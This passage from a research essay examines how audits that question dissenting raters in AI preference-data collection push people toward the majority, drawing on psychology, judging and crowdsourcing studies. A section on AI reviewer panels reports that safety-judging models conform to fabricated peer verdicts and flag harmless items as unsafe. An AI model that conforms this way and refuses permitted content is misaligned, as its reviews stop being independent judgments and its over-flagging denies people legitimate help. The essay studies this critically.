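In 1969 Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design by putting the confederates in the minority. They showed groups of six women 36 blue slides that differed in brightness and asked them to name the colour aloud. Two of the women were confederates who called every slide green. The other four said "green" in 8.42% of their answers, and 32% of them said it at least once. The share of green answers dropped to 1.25% when the confederates called only 24 slides green and the rest blue, and was 0.25% in a control group without confederates.

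A consistent minority can therefore move people on a plain matter of fact, but the effect was much smaller than that of Asch's majorities. This minority also had two members who supported each other every time, while the fifth rater is alone.

A minority may have more influence than people's public answers suggest. In a follow-up, participants sorted shades between blue and green in private after the group session. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more of the shades green, including people who had never said "green" aloud. A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues similarly found that minorities had their greatest effect in private, on matters only indirectly related to what they had argued for, and less effect on what people said in public. It also found that consistent minorities were more influential.

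A dissenting view also seems to make people consider more possibilities, whether or not it is right, while a majority view seems to narrow their attention to the majority's approach. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and Julianne Kwan, participants looked for words in strings of letters and learned that other people had spotted a word by reading backwards. If they believed that most of the group had done this, they concentrated on reading backwards. If they believed that only one person had, they read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words overall.

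Minorities seldom prevail. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 26 groups started with a wrong majority, and the correct minority gained ground in only four. Three of those four were estimating the market value of Coca-Cola, and the researchers suspect that participants had time to look it up. Participants could see one another's votes but couldn't argue. Good arguments might help a minority, but Becker and colleagues still expect minority wins to be the exception, and cite an analysis of jury deliberations in which the initial majority usually prevailed.

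### A dissenter whom the other raters never hear

These findings suggest that, to prevail, a minority needs others to know its view and encounter it often enough to notice that it is consistent. An ally helps a minority hold out. A rater in a pool where everyone works alone has almost none of these advantages.

In the conscription case, the four raters who marked the chatbot's answer as balanced never learn that anyone objected to the half-sentence on conscientious objectors. They can't reread the answer with that objection in mind, so they get neither the private change of view that Moscovici found nor the broader thinking that Nemeth found. If the fifth rater applies the same standard of balance to fifty political answers, the other raters don't see the consistency that makes a minority persuasive in a group. The platform may register it only as a low agreement score, which can make the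 fifth rater look unreliable.

Repeated contact is just as unlikely if the platform assigns different raters to each item. A dissenter may well have allies in the pool, such as someone who objected to a similar answer the day before, but neither knows about the other. A rater told only that "the majority" disagreed can't tell whether the split was four to one or three to two. In Asch's experiments, one other dissenter cut conformity by about three quarters, so leaving out the split could greatly affect how often raters conform.

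The rater does learn that the answer was unusual and that someone has noticed. A disagreement-triggered audit can therefore expose dissenters to majority pressure without letting them influence the majority directly. They can do so only through the reviewer, who may be able to correct the other ratings or clarify the instructions. PLLuM's reviewers had some scope for this, since they also checked the guidelines for gaps. If the reviewer can only accept or reject the fifth rating, even a convincing explanation won't change the other four.

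Bringing the raters together would let the dissenter explain their answer, but it would expose everyone to the pressures that Asch measured, and perhaps to the bullying that one worker described in Google's consensus meetings. Raters who work separately avoid these pressures. They can't copy answers they never see, so a split of four to one reflects five separate readings of the text, and a small majority can't grow through imitation. For this reason, Becker and colleagues recommend that groups that have to vote collect the votes independently. In their group whose wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%, the votes cast before anyone saw the others' answers would have shown how divided people were.

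A reviewer's query partly removes this protection, but only for the rater who receives it. The other four still know nothing about the fifth rater's standard of balance, so any resulting movement is likely to be toward the majority.

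## What do judges do when they are scored by how well they agree?

A rater who trusts their own judgment and doesn't care what other people think may still avoid disagreeing with them if disagreeing takes extra time or could lose the rater future work. This incentive is separate from the social pressures that Asch and Tetlock studied. Economists have modelled it in ordinary workplaces and looked for it among figure skating judges and appellate judges.

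### What an honest dissent costs

Suppose a rater prefers response B but thinks there is a probability q that the reference answer is A. A reviewer questions every rater who disagrees with the reference answer and nobody who agrees. Each query costs the rater an amount k, mostly in unpaid time. Then:

expected cost of answering B = qk

expected cost of answering A = (1 − q)k

extra cost of honesty = qk − (1 − q)k = (2q − 1)k

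If an explanation takes three unpaid minutes and the rater's time is worth $18 an hour, k is $0.90. A rater who is 70% sure that the reference answer is A expects to lose $0.63 by answering honestly and $0.27 by switching to A, so honesty costs an extra $0.36. That is nearly a quarter of the $1.50 the rater earns for a five-minute comparison at the same hourly rate.

If the reviewer instead picks ratings to question at random, honesty costs nothing extra. Questioning only a tenth of the disagreements would still penalize honesty, but by less than four cents.

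The true value of k is hard to know. Paying raters for the three minutes they spend explaining would remove the $0.90. But if a rater believes that each query raises the chance of losing $500 of future work by half a percentage point, that fear adds $2.50 to k.

Most people also put some value on giving their own answer. If h is the amount a rater would give up to do so, the rater switches only when (2q − 1)k is greater than h, or equivalently when:

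q > 1/2 + h/(2k)

When k is $0.90, a rater who values honesty at $0.20 (h) switches once q passes about 61%. A rater who values honesty at $0.90 or more never switches.

When q is below one half, the penalty becomes a reward for honesty, because a rater who expects to agree with the reference answer avoids queries by answering honestly. Raters who don't realize they are in the minority therefore have no reason to hide their views. Raters who know their opinions are unusual, such as a pacifist in a pool of mostly non-pacifists, do have a reason to switch their answers. The audit will tend to suppress the minority views that raters know are unusual and leave the others in the data.

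Audits also teach raters what to expect. Suppose the fifth rater in the conscription case starts with no idea how the others judge political answers, so q is 0.5 and honesty costs nothing extra. One simple way to update such a guess is Laplace's rule of succession:

q = (times the majority disagreed + 1) / (times the rater gave this kind of answer + 2)

If a reviewer questions three of the rater's first four answers of "slanted", q rises to 4/6 and the penalty to $0.30. If the reviewer questions nine of the first ten, q is 10/12 and the penalty is $0.60. The rater also learns from ratings that aren't questioned, because the majority agreed with those. The calculation assumes that the rater sees political questions as similar to one another, which won't always be true. Even so, an experienced rater should have a stronger incentive to switch than a new one.

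### The same audit can make raters read more carefully

A reviewer who questions every disagreement will catch a rater who clicks at random on about half of comparisons, which costs the rater an average of $0.45 per comparison. If careful reading would let that rater match the reference answer 80% of the time, the cost falls to $0.18. The rater saves $0.27, the equivalent of 54 seconds' pay at $18 an hour. So this audit discourages honest dissent, but it also gives a lazy rater a reason to read. Random audits give the same incentive only if reviewers can tell from the explanation whether a rater has done the reading.

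Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, analyses the same problem in firms. An employer often can't see how hard an employee has worked on a question, but can compare the employee's report with the supervisor's opinion. If the employee and supervisor have looked at the same facts, a match is a sign of effort. An employee who has some idea of the supervisor's opinion can improve the match by adjusting the report towards that opinion.

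In this argument, employees want to conform because of how the firm motivates them to work, not because they are timid, and this causes losses even if they don't mind financial risk. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether and accept less effort in return for honest reports. A developer faces a similar choice if its raters have learned to return the researchers' own opinions, which the researchers could have supplied without hiring anyone.

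Whether the employer has to choose between effort and truthful reports depends on what contracts are possible. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract, which they call an "integrity contract", can get both. Some payment schemes for raters are designed to do the same, including the peer truth serum, a bonus tested in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. Prendergast's warning applies most directly to much cruder schemes, which pay or punish raters based only on whether they match a reference answer.

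### Figure skating judges

Figure skating is a rare setting in which experts score the same performance and are then scored themselves. Until the early 2000s, judges marked each skater from 0.0 to 6.0 in steps of 0.1. In *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (2004), the economist Jungmin Lee explains that officials later assessed judges by how closely their marks matched those of the other judges. This is much closer to a disagreement-triggered audit than Asch's experiments were, since no one's career depended on their answers in those experiments.

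Lee (2004), in *Outlier Aversion in Evaluating Performance*, tested whether judges avoid marks that stand out. Within a competition, individual judges adjusted their scores to reach a target level of agreement with the rest of the panel. Tracking the same judge over several performances helps distinguish this behaviour from shared taste, because a judge who simply shared the panel's taste would have no need to adjust. Lee also found that the spread of marks across a panel depended on how judges were assessed. A later version, *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), reports the same movement towards agreement in World Championship scores from 2001 to 2003.

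When judges move their marks towards what they expect others to give, they can change the average as well as narrow the spread. In an invented example, three judges would give a skater 5.8, 5.6 and 5.4 on their own judgment. Because the skater has a modest reputation, each expects the others to give about 5.2. If all three move halfway towards that expectation, they give 5.5, 5.4 and 5.3. The gap between the highest and lowest marks halves, and the average falls from 5.6 to 5.4, even though every judge thought the skater deserved more than 5.2.

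In *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, Lee estimates that pressure to agree removes at least 14% of the information in judges' scores. If information is counted in independent judges, a panel of nine would provide less than eight independent judges would. The estimate is specific to skating and to Lee's model of it, and it can't be converted into a suppression rate for raters.

The evidence from the change in how judges were assessed is weaker than the evidence from tracking judges. It relies on reforms that followed vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, in which the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge gave which mark and began to count a random selection of the marks. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, notes that panels at major championships also grew from 9 judges to 14 immediately after the 2002 scandal. Judges had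 also just seen colleagues publicly disgraced. Any of these changes could have affected how far marks spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the change in assessment.

It is also unclear what skating judges had to fear. Cheng and Gonzalez report in *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating* that Lee's explanation is that judges whose marks deviate widely don't get assigned to later competitions. But Zitzewitz had earlier found that national federations, which chose the judges, tended to pick those with the strongest record of favouring their own country's skaters. Both could be true if a federation forgave deviations that helped its skaters and disliked the rest. For a rater, it likewise matters who decides about the next job and whether that person bases the decision on agreement or something else.

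Skating also shows how a panel can agree for bad reasons. In 2002, five judges allegedly arranged in advance to rank a Russian pair first. Five were enough on a panel of nine, because a skater's placing depended on the median ranking. If officials had questioned only the outliers, they would have questioned the four judges outside the alleged deal.

Officials still have reason to look at which judges deviate. After the reforms hid judges' identities, the advantage of having a judge from one's own country rose by about 20%, according to Zitzewitz. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but the reformers had promised a fall. Anonymity may free honest judges from pressure to match the panel, but it also makes biased judges harder to catch. A developer who stopped recording how individual raters differ would also lose information that helps identify biased raters.

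Raters rarely have a public reputation to protect, but like judges, they can learn from feedback. Cheng and Gonzalez describe research on synchronized swimming in which judges who knew how their colleagues had scored a performance gave later scores closer to the average. Raters learn the same kind of information from a reviewer's query.

### Penalties for disagreement on a labelling platform

The most relevant experiment with paid online workers gives some support to developers who reward agreement. In 2011 Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen published a study comparing financial and social incentives for content analysis, which involves reading material and answering questions about it. One incentive was a punishment for disagreeing with other workers. Workers were more accurate under the schemes that made them think ahead about how their peers would respond and tied money to the outcome.

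This goes against the simplest version of the worry, that any pressure to agree makes answers worse. The cost model suggests one reason is that when careful reading leads most people to the same answer, a worker who wants to match the others has to do the same work as one who wants to be right. Thinking about other people's answers may also help a worker understand the intended meaning of a vague question.

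But accuracy is a poor measure of what happens to legitimate minority judgments. If a question has one correct answer, a worker who drops an unusual answer has usually dropped a mistake. Questions like the conscription one have no answer key, so a similar experiment on them would need to record people's private views first and then count how many changed. Even on factual questions, the benefit depends on the other workers being right. A rater who knows the safe dose of paracetamol, but expects the other raters not to know it, has a financial reason to approve the wrong answer.

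### Appellate judges who have to write a dissent

Three judges normally hear a case in a US federal court of appeals. If they agree, one writes the opinion and the other two can sign it. A judge who disagrees can spend extra time writing a dissent, or keep quiet and join the others.

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, treat dissent as a trade-off between benefits and burdens. The burdens include the work of writing and the irritation of colleagues, who often have to revise the majority opinion to answer the objections. Majority opinions in their sample averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there wasn't. Hard cases could explain some of that gap, since they produce both long opinions and dissents, but a dissent still added nearly 1,400 words after the researchers controlled for several features of the case and the court. The benefit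 to the dissenter is usually small, since later opinions rarely cite dissents.

As the researchers predicted, judges dissented less often when they were busier. Dissents were also rarer in courts with fewer judges, where any two colleagues sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms. The contrast with the Supreme Court is much larger. About 62% of its cases had a dissent, compared with between 3% and 8% in the courts of appeals, depending on whether one counts unpublished decisions.

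A panel of nine judges is more likely to include a dissenter than a panel of three, but the researchers calculate that this would only roughly double the dissent rate. Supreme Court cases also tend to be harder and more political, so the lighter burden of dissenting there can't explain all of the remaining gap. Epstein and colleagues argue that it explains much of it, because the justices have fewer opinions to write and more clerks to help them.

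One of their hypothetical courts shows that judges can disagree often but rarely dissent in public. It has five judges appointed by a Republican president and seven by a Democratic one. A judge who sits with two appointees of the other party disagrees with them 40% of the time, but writes a dissent in only a quarter of those disagreements. The court then produces about 8 dissents per 100 cases, close to the rate in the researchers' sample of published opinions. If its judges dissented every time they disagreed, it would produce about 32. The one-in-four figure is an assumption, so the match doesn't prove that real judges hide three out of four disagreements.

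Supreme Court justices vote in conference before any opinion is published, so their first votes can be compared with their final ones. Epstein and colleagues cite research showing that at least one justice changed sides between the two stages in 36.6% of cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms. The changes generally went towards the majority. Justice White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he started in the minority, but to the minority in only 3.3% of those where he started in the majority. Some of these moves were surely sincere, since a justice can be persuaded by a draft opinion or satisfied by a change to it. People running a rater pool could at least make the same comparison if they recorded each rater's first answer before any query and kept it.

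Federal judges have jobs for life, which should make them bolder than contract raters. But they have to go on working with the people they contradict, and raters usually don't. The biggest difference is in bargaining power. A judge who feels strongly can threaten to write a dissent, and a colleague who cares less about the case may give way to avoid the trouble. Epstein and colleagues think this partly explains why one Democratic appointee can change the decisions of two Republican ones, and vice versa. The fifth rater can't make that kind of threat, because an objection causes no trouble for the other four.

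### Grant reviewers who score outside the range

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has a rule very close to an asymmetric justification burden. A few members of each review panel study an application in advance and explain their views to the others. After a discussion, they announce their final scores, which set a range from lowest to highest. NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, released in January 2026, says that any other member who has not taken part in the discussion must give a reason for scoring outside this range, but not for scoring inside it.

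The same guide says that the goal of discussion is "clarity, not consensus". There is a sensible case for the rule, because a silent reviewer's unusual score may rest on a fact that the panel should hear before it votes. NIH's *Study Section Cheat Sheet* tells the chair to ask whether anyone wishes to score outside the range, and why, which at least makes doing so normal. But a reviewer who disagrees mildly and doesn't want to speak can avoid the question by moving their score slightly to fit the range.

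An earlier version of the rule gave panel members more room to score outside the stated range. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010) describe the procedure used in early 2009 in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*. Members scored privately from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). They could go up to half a point outside the range of stated scores without telling anyone, and had to make a statement only if they went further. If the stated scores were 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, a member could silently give 2.1 but would have to speak up to give 2.2.

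For 80.2% of the 1,395 applications that Martin and colleagues examined, the panel's final average fell within the range of the scores that the assigned reviewers had given before the meeting. This does not establish that panel members deferred to the reviewers, because an average can hide a good deal of dissent. If 27 members score an application at 1.4 and three score it at 2.6, the average is 1.52, which is inside a range of 1.2 to 1.6 even though three members scored far outside it. If the rule did discourage dissent, individual scores should have bunched just inside the half-point limit, but the researchers analysed averages. They also had no comparison group of panels without the rule.

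The burden also depends on the discussion. Research summarized in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* suggests that assigned reviewers' scores generally move closer together as they talk. This narrows the range, so a member who hasn't changed their mind may end up outside it.

Explaining a score to an NIH panel probably takes less effort than answering a written query, but the member has to do it in front of colleagues. Under the current rule, the explanation can't reopen the discussion, but the other members hear it before they vote and can change their own scores. The other four raters in the conscription case never get that chance.

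## Does the pressure change when the reference answer comes from an AI model?

A developer can compare a rater with the majority only if several people judge the same item. An AI model can label every item cheaply, so the developer can question any rater whose answer differs from the model's. In the conscription case, the developer could question the fifth rater about an answer that nobody else had rated.

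### How far can a developer trust an AI reference?

AI models sometimes agree with people more than people agree with one another. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of classified web pages, six people labelled 1,150 documents by subject, type, depth of reasoning and educational level. Each agreed more with two AI models than with the other people, as measured by average kappa.

This can happen even if a model has no special insight into the disputed cases. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and each rater gives the majority's answer on 80% of items and dissents on a random 20%. Two raters then agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with each rater on 80% of items, so it looks like the best annotator in the pool even though it never gives a minority answer.

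*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a gap of this kind. AI judges marked answers to riddles and agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8. But each judge rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers labelled simply correct. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge would often repeat the first one's mistake. Even though riddles are easier to mark than political answers, the good overall kappa didn't show how often the judges rejected valid alternatives.

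### What pipelines do when a rater and a model disagree

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) removed two annotators from a dataset of British car adverts on the basis of an AI reference. University students had matched phrases in the adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for each car. A Gemini model then redid all 5,440 of these tasks, and the researchers scored 44 annotator identities against the model and, where they could, against other students. Their preregistered rule flagged an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other students. The rule flagged nobody because few students had done the same tasks.

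The researchers then removed two identities that had agreed poorly with the model alone. One was a pilot session with six records and a kappa of 0.03. The other had 24 records and a kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.64 between pairs of students. A manual review of all 30 records found that both had misread the task. For example, the word "Alarm" was linked to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. The researchers replaced all 30 with the model's labels.

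These removals look justified, because anyone can see that a steering wheel is not an alarm. But the planned safeguard, a second comparison with human peers, failed for lack of data, so manual review had to replace it. Many preference datasets also have little overlap between raters, and a manual reviewer can check much less when the question is whether an answer about conscription is balanced.

The language-learning company Duolingo gave annotators more protection in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about what short sentences reveal about the speaker, such as that they are an adult or a vegetarian. Annotators gave their labels before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed random cases and selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case was still ambiguous, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence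 for changing it.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking business chatbots in which a person and an AI judge also label each conversation independently. If their labels differ, another reviewer sees both labels and the AI judge's reasoning before deciding. The procedure doesn't mention any reasoning from the first rater. That rater doesn't have to write a justification, but the reviewer may see only the AI judge's reasoning. When agreement falls, the developer can investigate both the raters and the judge without assuming which is at fault.

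*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 people to compare messages drafted by AI agents and mark any that leaked private information. After a rater had submitted labels, a preference and an explanation, the screen showed an AI-written comparison of the information in the two messages. The comparison gave no verdict on privacy, and the screen warned that it might be incorrect and encouraged raters to disagree.

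Raters could then revise anything they had submitted. The description of the annotation process doesn't include how many did, so the effect of the comparison is unknown. Committing to an answer first probably made raters harder to sway, as it did for participants in Deutsch and Gerard's experiments. But a list of differences can still direct attention to some details and away from others, even when it includes no verdict.

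Some methods change the data without contacting the rater. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares ways of cleaning preference data. Several of them treat a rating as incorrect if an AI judge or a group of reward models scores the rejected response higher. Developers can then delete the rating or reverse it. If four raters agree and one dissents, reversing the dissenting rating makes the split five to nothing, just as if that rater had given in and switched.

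Good evidence suggests that reversal can work as intended. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that combined two reward models, and people who checked the results agreed with 92% of the reversed preferences. They agreed with only 57% when the filter was one ordinary reward model. The better filter's reversals evidently reflected more than the reward models' own biases. But if nine people in ten prefer response A, a new person will usually approve of reversing a rating for B, whether the original rater was careless or had a good reason. The check therefore shows that most of the reversed ratings were unpopular, but it doesn't establish that they were mistakes.

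### People who see the model's answer first

Most of these pipelines collect the human answer before showing any AI output. Experiments on labelling with AI suggestions show why the order matters.

In *The LLM Effect*, an early study, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's labels already filled in. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. The sample was very small, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript.

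In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a much larger, preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main task, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. A majority of the five applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when workers couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

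The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers applied also rose, from 8% when they were unaided to 38% when the screen highlighted the labels in advance. The content of the data changed too, with workers applying the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts when unaided and to 19 when they saw text suggestions.

Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since it is easy to overlook a theme in a list of 20, but the experiment had no expert answer key to check them against. It does show that people shift their answers a long way towards a model's even when there is no penalty for disagreeing, and that the judgments of five people who have seen the same suggestion are no longer independent.

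People differ in how readily they follow a model. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with favourable attitudes to AI left more of a model's labelling errors uncorrected, while sceptics corrected more errors but also changed more correct labels. That task had objectively correct answers, but if the pattern holds for contested questions, the raters who keep disagreeing with a model's answer will disproportionately be people who distrust AI, whatever the merits of their views.

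None of these experiments penalized disagreement with the model. An audit would, and in the cost model from the previous section, honesty costs more the surer a rater is that their answer differs from the reference. A rater usually has to guess what the majority thinks, but can ask a chatbot what a similar model would answer. If being queried about a rating costs the rater $0.90, and the chatbot's reply makes the rater 95% sure of disagreeing with the reference instead of 70%, the extra cost of honesty rises from $0.36 to $0.81. Raters who copy a chatbot's answers would also pass the audit easily.

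### Would AI reviewers resist a majority?

A developer could replace the human raters, or the people who review them, with several AI models. The models would not fear losing work or looking foolish, but they can still follow a majority. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested this with six open-weight models. Each model judged whether an item was safe or unsafe, then judged it again after reading six short statements that the researchers had written and attributed to peers. The models never saw one another's real votes.

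All six peers gave the wrong label in some trials and the right label in others. In the control condition, all six abstained. This control is needed because asking again with silent peers present was enough to change the verdicts. The average model wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items when alone and 56.5% with silent peers.

Hu and Qu then looked at cases where a model's verdict with silent peers differed from the label that the other peers asserted. The models switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time when the peers called the item unsafe, but switched to "safe" only 16.8% of the time when the peers called it safe.

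A reviewer who thinks an item is harmless usually gives in to a majority that wants to flag it, while one who thinks it is harmful usually holds out. In one example, all six models judged a question about the best way to gut a fish to be safe, then flagged it after the peers called it unsafe. A reward model trained on such verdicts could learn to penalize harmless answers.

Voting did not correct the shift. Hu and Qu's panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did. If each model wrongly flags a harmless item with probability p, and their errors are independent, the panel does so with probability:

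P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The wrong message raised the average p from 56.5% to 87.5%. At 87.5%, the formula gives 97%, and using each model's own rate gives almost exactly 100%. The real panel flagged every harmless item, compared with 43% when peers were silent. The share of harmful items it missed rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

The 75.3% and 16.8% figures come from different mixes of items and models, so they do not show a tendency shared by all models. One model readily followed the peers in both directions, another rarely did in either, and two had few or no cases that could test a push towards "unsafe". When a single supposed senior reviewer called harmful items safe, one model changed nearly all of its correct verdicts, while two others changed none.

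The six main models are also small and fairly old, so this experiment can't show how the strongest current models would behave. Newer models are not necessarily more resistant. Among four OpenAI models tested separately, gpt-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 8–20% of harmless items, depending on the dataset, but the newer gpt-5.4-mini did so on 12–58%.

In another experiment, unanimous peers corrected some of the models' mistakes but had a larger effect when they were wrong. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, followed by answers from six simulated peers. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that models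 corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

Part of this difference may arise because the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could help. Even so, if AI reviewers see one another's verdicts, one that correctly disagrees with the rest could easily switch to their wrong verdict.

Keeping the reviewers apart prevents this imitation, as it does with people, but it doesn't make their errors independent. When the models in Hu and Qu's panel voted alone, they still tended to misjudge the same items. The panel wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items, but would have flagged only 8.6% if the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates.

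### Can a reference model keep excluding the same views?

Suppose a developer drops the fifth rating on the conscription answer, along with others like it, and trains a reference model on the rest. The model learns that half a sentence about conscientious objectors is enough for balance. When the developer uses the model to check new raters, anyone who objects to such an answer disagrees with the reference and gets a query. If those raters give in or lose their work, the next model learns from even fewer objections.

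No published study seems to have followed this whole loop in a rater pool, but two of its steps have some support. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered unsafe certain kinds of content that the majority had labelled safe. A model trained only on the majority's labels would not learn those objections. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI model can replace human annotators. In a simulation for the paper, a model that followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. A developer who relied on the basic test would therefore tend to choose a model that shared the majority's views.

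One of the cleaning methods in *Clean First, Align Later* contains a short version of the loop. It trains reward models on a dataset, then uses them to look for errors in the same dataset. For each rating, it subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score, and treats the ratings with the lowest differences as incorrect. If four of five raters prefer A to B and the reward model has learned this split accurately, each rating for A gets +1.39 and the rating for B gets −1.39. The method would select the dissenting rating for removal or reversal before the others, and would treat a careless click for B the same way.

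The loop can also make a model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions.

The closest test of repeated training comes from scientific peer review. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), training on AI-written reviews made AI reviewers' judgments more alike. The effect was stronger when the previous generation of the model had also trained on such reviews. This supports the idea that variety can shrink further over generations, but the experiment did not track a particular minority view or use a model to audit people.

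The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which learn from far more than one developer's ratings. Their training data on conscription probably includes the case for conscientious objection many times, so such a model might give the same answer as the fifth rater rather than the other four.

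## Does questioning dissenters make the labels more accurate?

A developer has good reason to question dissenters when a task has right answers and most raters find them. Suppose five raters independently answer a question with two options, and each is right with probability p. The chance that four are right and one is wrong is 5p⁴(1 − p), and the chance that four are wrong and one is right is 5(1 − p)⁴p. Dividing one by the other gives:

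odds that a lone dissenter is wrong = p³/(1 − p)³

When p is 0.9, the odds that a lone dissenter is wrong are 729 to 1. A reviewer who checks lone dissenters will therefore nearly always find a mistake, compared with one time in ten when checking ratings at random. Asking for an explanation is also fairer than Nvidia's filter, which dropped outlying ratings without letting raters defend them.

The odds against a lone dissenter fall quickly as questions get harder. At p = 0.6 they are about 3.4 to 1. If a question misleads most people, so that p is 0.4, the lone dissenter is right about three times in four.

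Several experiments have tested whether people label more accurately when they give reasons or hear objections, but none has tested an audit in which only the dissenter has to explain.

### Answering a written objection

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a sentence and asked whether it established that a person had lived in a certain place. The right answer depended on official guidelines, and some of these were counterintuitive. For example, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but merely working in a place did not. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially difficult.

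In an experiment with ten of these sentences, 51 workers only gave answers. Another 116 answered, wrote a reason, read an argument for the opposite answer and then could change their answer. The first group was right 59% of the time and the second 71%. Before any changes, the second group's answers were 66% accurate, so having to write reasons may explain more than half of the gain. The researchers couldn't rule out that the extra work had put off some less careful workers.

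This is good evidence for asking raters to explain themselves. But everyone in the second group had to explain every answer, whether or not others agreed with it, so the experiment doesn't support asking only dissenters to explain themselves.

In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer because of a bad opposing argument as corrected a wrong one. For the later experiment, the researchers used arguments by the most accurate workers from a previous run. They also compared workers' arguments with arguments they wrote themselves. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading the researchers'. The researchers detected no difference in how often these changes led to the right answer. A reviewer probably argues better than most raters, so a rater who gives way to a reviewer wasn't necessarily wrong.

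The full MicroTalk system reached 84% accuracy, using only workers who had written fairly complex explanations during training. For the same money, a simple majority vote reached 58%, and a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability reached 64%. Adding more voters didn't help, which implies that most workers were wrong on about four in ten of these questions. An audit that treated the majority answer as correct would have questioned the workers who got those questions right.

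MicroTalk collected reasons for both answers, but the first person to disagree did more work. If two workers said yes and a third said no, the second worker only had to answer. The third had to answer, write a reason and consider the first worker's argument. If the third worker then switched to yes, their reason was deleted, so nobody else read it. If they stuck with no, everyone who later said yes had to consider their argument. The researchers paid five cents for each step, which made the extra work less of a penalty.

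### Talking to someone who disagrees

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) had pairs of workers with different answers discuss them in a live chat. On 23 questions like MicroTalk's, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when workers read a single written argument. On a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames, with about seven to ten possible answers per question, the accuracy of twelve workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

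The researchers read the chats to find out why people had changed their answers. On the questions about where someone had lived, 79% of changes came from a convincing argument, and most of the rest came from learning something about the rules. On the word puzzles, 55% came from an argument, 28% from agreeing on what a word or concept meant, and 17% from understanding the rules better.

Workers could discuss the same question with several partners in turn, so someone persuaded by a minority answer could pass it on to people they had previously agreed with. The fifth rater in the conscription case cannot spread their answer this way.

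Both tasks had answers the researchers could check, and both people in each pair could ask for reasons. On the word puzzles, workers also earned a bonus for ending with the correct answer, whatever their partner thought. An audit that rewards agreement with the majority gives raters a different incentive.

Chen and colleagues warn that argument doesn't suit every task. A chat took a worker nearly four minutes on average, compared with 14 seconds for reconsidering an answer after reading one argument. They suggest that people collecting training data may do better to gather more labels and accept some errors. OpenAI's project on summarizing Reddit posts offers some support for this. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that low-confidence ratings were less useful than confident ones, but that including them still improved the reward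 model.

An audit might be worth doing if it also prevented later mistakes. Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, tested whether discussion has this effect. Two workers answered separately, saw each other's answers and then had two minutes to explain their reasoning and discuss the task. They did better than people working alone at labelling images, reading text in images and transcribing speech, but they did no better when they later worked alone. In a second set of experiments, on nutrition, workers improved on later questions only if an expert had given them feedback and the new questions involved related concepts. The feedback probably caused the improvement. A reviewer who correctly explains a misunderstood rule may therefore help a rater for some time afterwards.

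### When one person in a group disagrees

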